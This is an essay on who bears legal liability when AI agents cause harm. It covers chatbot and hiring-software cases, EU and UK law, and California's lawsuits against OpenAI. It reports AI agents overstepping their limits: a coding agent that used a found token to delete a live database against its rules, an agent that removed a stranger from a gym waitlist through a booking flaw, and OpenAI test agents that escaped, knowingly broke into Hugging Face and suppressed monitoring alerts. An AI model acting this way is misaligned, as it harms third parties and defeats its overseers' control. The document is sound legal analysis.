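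An indemnity may still shift the final cost to a business customer. The developer can also present its terms as evidence that it told the user to supervise, as Tesla did with the warnings in its manual. A jury may find this persuasive, but the jury can also ask whether the company made supervision practical.

### When a business uses someone else's software

A business that puts an AI system in front of the public has a weaker case for blaming the software. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give this discount after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and it refused to pay.

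A member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

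Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, and Moffatt was a customer, not a third party. But the reasoning would apply to a shop whose refund agent misleads a buyer. The shop chose to communicate with buyers through software, so it is responsible for the information the software gives them, whoever built the model. The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's supplier was also at fault, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

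In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of software that employers use to screen applications, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was repeatedly rejected, once less than an hour after he had applied in the middle of the night.

Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer. But American discrimination laws count an employer's "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the claim proceed on this basis. She reasoned that if employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, as Mobley alleged, Workday was doing the work of a human recruiter and could be liable like one. She contrasted this with an employer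 using a spreadsheet to sort candidates, where the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The case is less useful to victims of a software error or a burst of automated spending, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws. It matters more widely for its reasoning that a supplier takes on some responsibility when its software makes the customer's decisions. The customer can still be liable under this approach, so a claimant could pursue both.

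### Nine seconds at PocketOS

With a coding agent, there may be four companies to pursue. In late April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent built by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential failed. The agent searched for another, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud host in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were lost too. This took about nine seconds, and no human had to confirm the deletion.

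PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later listed the ones it had broken. Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the loss.

| Company | What it controlled | The case against it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | The task, the files and the credentials within the agent's reach | It left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it |
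| Cursor (tool maker) | How the agent worked and when it had to ask | Its agent could delete data without asking anyone |
| Anthropic (model maker) | How reliably the model followed instructions | Its model broke clear rules |
| The cloud host | What the token allowed and how deletion worked | It carried out an irreversible deletion without a second step |

Each could also blame the others. Anthropic could argue that no model is perfectly reliable and that the token should not have been there. Cursor could argue that PocketOS chose how much freedom to give the agent. The host could argue that it received a valid request from its customer's account. PocketOS could reply that it had forbidden this kind of action.

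Suppose a traveller arrives at an airport, finds that her rental booking no longer exists, and has to pay twice as much for another car. She can claim against the rental business, with which she has a contract, and the rental business can claim against PocketOS. If she sued the four technology companies directly, she would have to prove what each did wrong, and she might still recover nothing because her loss is purely financial. If a court divided the blame as the Benavides jury did, she would also bear the share of any company that could not pay.

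Brinsa concludes that the word "developer" is too imprecise to decide liability in such cases, because a model maker, a tool maker and even a customer can each do part of a developer's work. A company that built the model and the tool, ran them on its own servers and set the permissions would fill most rows of the table by itself.

### Can the human really supervise?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2016 paper that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system even when that human had little control over it. She called this human a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

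One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. Another example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a misleading indicator light led operators to believe an open valve had closed.

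The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe fits her argument too. Uber had built the driving system and was operating the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Even when one company is both developer and operator, the company or the public can still blame an employee.

The problem is most severe in the PocketOS case, because nobody could have noticed and stopped the deletion in the nine seconds it took. Calling a person the agent's supervisor in such a case would give the victim someone to blame without making anyone safer. An approval prompt before the deletion would have given that person a real chance to intervene.

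McGee's case is harder. He could have looked up and stopped the car, so Elish's argument does not clear him. But a driver's attention easily wanders on a long drive when the car steers itself. Federal safety regulators concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with extensive control over the car. The jury's division of blame seems reasonable given both facts, even if the exact percentages are open to argument.

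### The case for making users pay

Users still decide what the agent should do, which accounts and files it may use, and whether the job is suitable for an agent, and nobody else can make those choices for them. PocketOS knew where its live data was and how bad it would be to lose it, while Anthropic and Cursor had no obvious way of knowing. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had, and that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do. A user who expects someone else to pay has less reason to restrict that access.

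Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of tools that can be used well or badly. In 2024, before he became chair, he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company should be liable for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. Tesla would not easily have escaped liability even under this standard, since it had recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts.

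Tesla and its supporters also argue that makers who must pay for their customers' recklessness will stop offering useful features. Tesla says almost any safety feature will encourage a few drivers to take risks while protecting many others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that even the proposed improvements carry risks, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake when nothing is in its way and be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the braking claim, but it has less force against the other two. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, or checked that the driver was watching, and still left the feature available to careful drivers on the roads it was designed for.

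The case for user liability is therefore strongest for decisions the user makes before the agent starts work. Someone who gives an agent the password to a company's live database, when a copy would do, has been careless in an ordinary way and should bear part of the loss. It is much harder to justify blaming the same person for a step the agent chose halfway through the task and completed before anyone could react. Even the decisions users make beforehand depend partly on the developer. If an email agent offers only full access to a mailbox or none, the user has little opportunity to be careful.

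## Is a company that hosts an AI agent its operator?

Suppose a traveller asks a hosted agent for a hotel room in a town with no vacancies, and the agent gets her one by cancelling a stranger's reservation. The developer ran the agent on its own servers, but the traveller gave the agent the task and her login to the booking site. Each can argue that the other was the operator, and the stranger's claim may depend on who is right, because the operator should have been supervising the agent.

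### Control over a robotaxi, a rented car and an agent

Most people would say that Waymo operates its robotaxis and that a renter operates a rented car. A hosted agent resembles both the robotaxi and the rented car in some respects.

| | Robotaxi ride | Rented car | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The passenger | The renter | The user |
| Who chooses the steps | The company's software | The renter | The developer's software |
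| Who grants access | The company decides where the car may go | The renter decides where to drive, within the rental contract | The user hands over accounts, files and cards; the developer decides which tools the agent has |
| Who watches | The company can, remotely | The renter | The developer can; the user sees what the interface displays |
| Who can stop it | The company; the passenger can ask the car to pull over | The renter | Both |
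| Who can update it | The company | The carmaker or the rental company | The developer |
| Who keeps the records | The company | The car stores some data; the rental company may hold more | The developer; the user sees a part |

The user of a hosted AI agent sets its goal, much like a robotaxi passenger choosing a destination. Nobody treats the passenger as the driver, because the company's software chooses every turn. Similarly, the host's software decides which websites the agent visits and what it does there. Only the host can correct a fault for every user at once, and it can notice patterns across thousands of tasks that no single user would see. The user may have a stop button, but that is little help to someone who is asleep or, as at PocketOS, has nine seconds to react.

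The argument that the user is the operator rests mainly on the access the user gives the agent. A robotaxi passenger gives the company an address, while an agent's user may hand over an inbox, a bank card and a goal the developer has never seen. Waymo also decides in advance which streets its cars serve, whereas a general-purpose agent accepts almost any task. A host that can monitor millions of tasks doesn't watch any one of them the way a driver watches the road. The renter of a car is its driver, even though the rental company owns the car, services it and can often track it.

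The rental comparison has a serious weakness, however, because a renter steers the car and the user of an agent usually doesn't steer the agent. If the harm comes from a step the agent chose, the host looks like Waymo. If it comes from the task itself, or from access the user should never have granted, the user looks more like the renter. The agent's settings also matter, since a user who approves every action is close to a driver, while one who leaves the agent to work overnight is close to a passenger. A court can therefore ask who controlled the step that caused the harm, without picking one operator for the whole product, and hold both parties liable if both controlled it.

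### The legal tests on offer

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI, which does not bind courts. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how autonomous the system was and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised.

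Misuse by a user, however, weighs against holding the company liable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. The Taskforce makes exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for companies that could and should have prevented the misuse. Hosts seem more exposed to the second exception than publishers of downloadable models, because only a host can cut off a user in the middle of a task.

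The Taskforce does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce also rejects vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts. A few duties are so strict that delegating the work is no excuse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a hospital that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The hospital could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The host of a booking agent is unlikely to owe strangers such a duty, so a stranger would have to prove that the host was negligent.

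Yiheng Yao of Stanford, in *Acting with AI*, looks instead at how the human and the agent shared the planning, and distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product law applies.
- In collaborative planning, either the human sets a goal and the agent works out the means, or the agent recommends a course and the human carries it out.
- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, as when a companion chatbot gradually starts to encourage self-harm.

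Yao wants courts to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. They would check the agent's log for an ordinary chain of means and ends linking the user's goal to that step. For example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorised the sponsorship, but it was a means to his goal, so Yao classes it as collaborative planning. If the agent had started trading shares for no reason connected with Davos, that would have been drift.

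Each class leads to a different legal doctrine. Yao compares an agent that chooses the means to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for how the contractor works. Drift resembles a legal "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private purposes and the employer stops being liable. In both cases, Yao shifts responsibility from the user towards the developer, especially if the agent acted without asking and the step was irreversible or affected a third party. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority may share the blame.

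These comparisons give a stronger reason for the user not to be liable than for the developer to be liable. A victim can sue a contractor or an employee who strays from the job, but not an AI agent, so Yao has to argue separately that the developer is liable, mostly from the law on defective products. Taken literally, the frolic doctrine would even excuse a company whose own agent strayed from its task, which Yao plainly does not intend.

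Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise a Stanford white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems act in the world but do not exist as legal persons. They argue that a court can attribute an agent's conduct to a person or company without deciding whether the agent has a mind. To judge whether the conduct counts as intentional, the court would consider:

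- how far the agent went beyond its instructions
- how persistently it pursued its aim past obstacles
- whether its design invited trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- the setting in which it acted, including whether vulnerable people used it

Gervais and Nay's proposal could help with wrongs that require intent, such as fraud. It is less useful for identifying the operator, because it would allow attribution to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

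*Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, argues that current law depends on user control and developer foreseeability. Someone who drafts a contract with ChatGPT controls the result and is responsible for its errors. The maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee how it might hurt patients. The law works as long as one of the two is clear, but an agent can make both unclear, because the user doesn't choose the steps and the developer can't predict the tasks. Mukherjee and Chang would therefore place liability on whoever could best control the risk beforehand, instead of trying to trace each cause. In high-risk fields, that could mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy their systems.

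### Where the tests disagree

In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's user had reportedly let it blog without reviewing its posts. If a developer had hosted that agent, would the developer have been its operator?

For a defamation claim, the Taskforce would ask who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company that reviews output by hand before it appears is more likely to meet that test, so a host that never checked the output might face less risk of liability. Yao would probably hold the developer primarily liable for letting the agent publish accusations without a human check. The user's share of the liability would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

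The tests also treat intent differently. Gervais and Nay would let a court infer it partly from what the agent did. The Taskforce, at least for the tort of deceit, requires that a human developer or user intended the false statement or was reckless about its truth. Without evidence of what those people knew, a claim that might succeed under Gervais and Nay's approach would fail in England.

Yao disagrees with Mukherjee and Chang's *Fluid Agency* about whether records can show where a task went wrong. Yao's method depends on logs, but Mukherjee and Chang object that logs record a system's inputs and outputs, not how it adapted in between. Their objection is persuasive for a chatbot that changes over months of conversation, but weaker for a cancelled hotel booking, where the log should show what the user asked for, what the agent did and whether it asked first. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee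 and Chang propose a method for tracing fault between developers, deployers and users, so they evidently don't consider the task hopeless.

### What EU law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, who operated an agent is largely irrelevant, because liability depends on who made the product and whether it was defective. Software counts as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, so a hosted agent qualifies. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. In England, by contrast, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under current product liability law, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

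Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, markets it under their own name or develops it for their own use. A company that develops an agent and uses it in its own business may therefore count as a manufacturer even if it has never sold the agent. American product liability, by contrast, generally requires a commercial seller.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The directive removes this defence if the product was still under the manufacturer's control and the defect came from software, a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates, directly or through another company, counts as control. A host will nearly always have that ability, so it remains responsible for defects that appear long after launch.

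The directive is much less generous about losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes
- destroyed or corrupted data that they did not use for professional purposes

A person could therefore bring a claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but a company in PocketOS's position could not. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim under the directive, though they may be under national law. The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence, but they still have to establish a defect, and one bad choice does not necessarily make an agent defective.

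The EU's AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate victims. It defines a "provider" as someone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is someone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private purposes. A company that builds a system and uses it itself is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The main high-risk rules have yet to take effect, according to Axios.

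These definitions are harder to apply to a hosted agent. Its developer is the provider, and a business that uses it for work is a deployer. When a private person uses it to book a holiday, only the host could be the deployer, but it is unclear whether running a system on someone else's behalf counts as using it under one's own authority. Most holiday bookings wouldn't fall into the high-risk class anyway.

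### The Munich ruling against Google

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its hosted AI produces. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search said the publisher was known for dubious practices, linked it to unrelated companies and described subscription traps. None of the web pages the summary cited connected the publisher to those companies. The publisher and a subsidiary complained in February 2026, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google replied three weeks later, asking for more information.

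On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction covering most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information and was liable only once it knew of an obvious violation. The court held that the summary was Google's own content, because Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with the pages it cited. The court added that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims would have a gap in their protection, because the publishers could not sue websites that had never made the false claims.

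In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Two parts of that theory would also suit hosted agents. The host alone controls the software, and the victim may have no one else to sue when an agent takes a step that nobody requested. But the ruling concerned statements, not actions, and the person searching had not given Google access to any account. This kind of injunction also requires no proof of fault, but a claim for compensation might. The court also found that the AI Act only allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

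Schneier, who welcomed the ruling, argues that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, as an employee acts for an employer. This argument works well for Google's summaries, but when a company hosts a shopping agent for a customer, both could be described as deploying it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is developing such agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers did not want.

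### One gym booking, four arrangements

The Australian gym incident shows how much depends on where an agent runs. ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026 and called the user Andrew. He was running OpenClaw, open-source software that turns an AI model into an agent, and had connected it to Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that it had already removed the person in first place, using a flaw in the booking software. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

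Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for. The Next Web says that the removal came before the request, while Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says that it came after. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in any case asked for something that no legitimate feature offered. But the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, describes the removal as something Andrew had not explicitly approved (ASD, 2026). Some readers doubt the whole story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

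If Andrew had downloaded the model as well as OpenClaw, he would have been the only operator. The person he displaced would have to show that he was careless, perhaps because he let an agent act without restrictions on a system other people relied on. The model's developer would have a good argument that it could not foresee this use.

Andrew's position was closer to that of a business that builds a model into its own service. He chose the tools and permissions, while Anthropic ran the model and could have made it refuse. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually reject this kind of behaviour. If a concierge company had built the agent and offered it to gym members, the claim against it would be stronger than one against Andrew, because the company would have chosen the tools and profited from them. Mallesons' *Agentic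 AI* expects that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do.

If a developer had hosted the whole agent, Andrew would have contributed only his request and his login. The developer would have decided whether the agent could cancel bookings without confirmation. Under Yao's test, removing a rival counts as collaborative planning because it is a means to getting a place, and the missing confirmation is a reason to hold the developer responsible. The Taskforce would ask whether the act was foreseeable. A host could hardly argue that it wasn't, because ASD had already warned that agents may find loopholes that satisfy a request in ways the user never intended. If Andrew had told the agent to get him to the top by any means, however, he should bear a substantial share of the blame.

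In all of these versions, the company behind the booking software may share responsibility because it left the flaw open. The displaced gym-goer would still struggle to recover anything for losing a place on a waiting list, and the EU directive would not cover that loss.

If the agent had been sent to the gym's website for the developer's own testing, the developer would have no user to blame. It could still point to the flaw in the booking software, but the flaw would not excuse exploiting it.

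## What does the law say when a developer's own agents harm a stranger?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's computer systems without permission. No customer was involved, so OpenAI cannot blame a user the way Tesla blamed the driver George McGee. If existing law holds any developer liable for the actions of agents it operates, it should hold OpenAI liable here.

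Two plaintiffs have sued over the incident, and neither is Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued on September 29, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on November 16. Both filed in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that LASST's suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue AI. Both cases are at an early stage. Bonta was still explaining his suit to the public in a newsletter on November 22, according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), and neither case had a reported ruling by early December.

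### LASST's claims

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused something else to access them, that it took or used data from them, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the law's term for harmful code such as a virus.

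The Act lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for damages. LASST owned none of the computers, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A business that breaks almost any other law in the course of its work engages in an unlawful practice. To win on this ground, LASST still has to prove every element of the hacking violation, including that OpenAI acted knowingly.

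The lawsuit also claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair whether or not it was a crime. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the allegation that OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and leaves other people to bear the harm, while signing a letter that urges other organisations' leaders to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the state's suit, makes much the same complaint. This claim doesn't depend on who knew what, but its outcome is harder to predict because some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy that the legislature has written into law.

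LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from knowingly using unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot win under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

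The proposed wording may not achieve that. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, and after another break-in it could again say that it hadn't known. An order that listed precautions, such as having someone watch every test of a model with hacking skills, would be harder for OpenAI to obey without changing its practices.

OpenAI called the incident serious and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but described the suit as "completely without merit".

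### Can a nonprofit bring this case?

Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours" on the incident that would have gone to other projects. They spent that time explaining the break-in to officials, advocacy groups and the public, and have held three briefings.

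That may be enough to give LASST standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that salaried staff time can count as lost money if the organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission and wasn't just preparing to sue. LASST's position is weaker because briefing people about dangerous technology sounds like its normal work. OpenAI will presumably ask which projects suffered. LASST would probably have failed in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in a 2024 abortion-drug case that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

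On November 12, four nonprofits, among them Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists Whitmer among the lawyers and opens with the Hugging Face incident. If courts decide that diverted staff time is not a loss, groups like these will generally have to leave such cases to the state or to the companies whose systems the agents entered.

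### California's claims

California Attorney General Bonta does not need to show any loss of his own. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit makes two claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight while it removed safeguards from experimental models, and it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. In a case brought by the state, the statements only have to be likely to deceive people, so the state doesn't have to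 find anyone who relied on them. The agents' intent doesn't matter either, because humans made the promises. The result will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a court can check a promise of constant monitoring against the facts, but a promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague to be false.

The other claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the other alleged incidents, in which agents entered RubyGems (a library of shared code), took data from Australian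 government websites and reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret on its own because a loss of control could be a break-in at another company or an agent that briefly ignored an instruction inside a sealed test. These do not endanger the public equally.

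American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. OpenAI cannot make that argument about agents it was running on its own systems, so being the operator as well as the developer makes the state's case against it stronger.

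OpenAI has a better argument about timing. A court orders a defendant to end a nuisance only if the nuisance is continuing, and OpenAI says it has strengthened the safeguards across its research systems. The state replies that more incidents keep emerging. But some of these took place before July, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of a continuing danger. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

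The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

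OpenAI's spokesperson said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical report and the independent report it had also published, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material.

### The defence that California removed

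AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section and argues that OpenAI is responsible as "both the developer and deployer" of the agents.

Section 1714.46 prevents a developer from arguing that its agent's independent decision broke the chain of cause and effect, an argument it might otherwise have made. Courts sometimes accept this argument when a human intervenes. For example, a caretaker who leaves a ladder in a yard may escape liability if a burglar uses it to reach a neighbour's window, because the burglar freely chose to commit a crime.

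The section does not create a new right to sue, and it does not make developers strictly liable. It expressly leaves them free to use their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to present evidence that someone else was at fault. OpenAI could therefore still argue:

- that its conduct did not cause a particular loss, for example because a customer of Hugging Face lost data in an unrelated failure
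- that it could not reasonably have foreseen that its agents would attack another company
- that others share the fault, such as a company whose faulty software let the agents out

A company may be able to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do what it did. This foreseeability argument is close to the defence the law forbids, that the agent acted by itself. Courts will have to separate the two, probably by asking what the company knew about its models and not how independent the agent was. OpenAI's position looks weak on that test. According to the state's complaint, the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI has also replied publicly that every major lab has identified the problem, which makes it harder to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

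Shared fault would help OpenAI less in California than it helped Tesla in Florida, where Tesla owed only its own third of the victims' losses. In a California negligence case, defendants who share the blame are each liable for all of the victim's economic losses, minus the victim's own share of the fault. If a jury put 60% of the fault on OpenAI, 30% on a software supplier and 10% on Hugging Face, Hugging Face could collect 90% of its economic losses from OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to recover the supplier's 30% from the supplier.

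### Whose intent counts?

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's version requires them to do so knowingly. Section 1714.46 removes neither requirement. A company that denies having known about a break-in is disputing part of the claim rather than blaming the AI.

The law is hard to apply because nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. The agents were very persistent in pursuing the break-in. LASST's complaint cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to which some agents' written reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written this while breaking into a competitor's computers for work, a prosecutor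 would have strong evidence of knowledge, and the employer might be vicariously liable. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, and the people at OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is awkward for the Trump administration, which prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make the creators of AI liable for it.

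LASST tries to establish knowledge in two ways. First, it alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. That argument works only if a court treats an agent's knowledge as the company's. Gervais and Nay's proposal to infer intent from an agent's conduct would support this, but no court is known to have adopted it. Second, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

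Wilful blindness is the more conventional argument. Under federal law, a person must believe that something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. A shopkeeper who suspects that his supplier's phones are stolen and tells the supplier never to mention where they come from is wilfully blind. If he never thinks to ask, he is only careless, which isn't enough. LASST would need evidence that someone at OpenAI suspected the agents were attacking outside systems and chose not to look, since evidence that the company missed warning signs would show only negligence.

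Weil's warning is therefore right about hacking law but too broad if it covers every kind of claim. Negligence doesn't require intent, and a developer that tests a model trained to hack and doesn't watch it closely may well be careless. Intellectual property law might also apply to some of this conduct. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, reports that the download of private code and data from Hugging Face has raised the question of whether developers are liable for infringement by their agents. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, although courts usually require some deliberate act of copying by the defendant. A company can also be liable for taking trade secrets even if it merely had reason to know that someone had obtained them improperly.

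### Losses that fall between the claims

Another weakness of negligence is that it limits recovery for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, thousands of residents left the area and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover in negligence because they had lost only money.

Most of Hugging Face's losses were probably the costs of investigating the break-in, repairing its systems and reassuring customers. Hugging Face might argue that the agents damaged its property by interfering with its computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that sending unwanted messages through a company's computers was not a trespass when the computers kept working normally. Hugging Face would therefore want to show that the agents altered or impaired its systems. A company that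 merely lost a day's work because Hugging Face was busy with repairs would have a much weaker claim.

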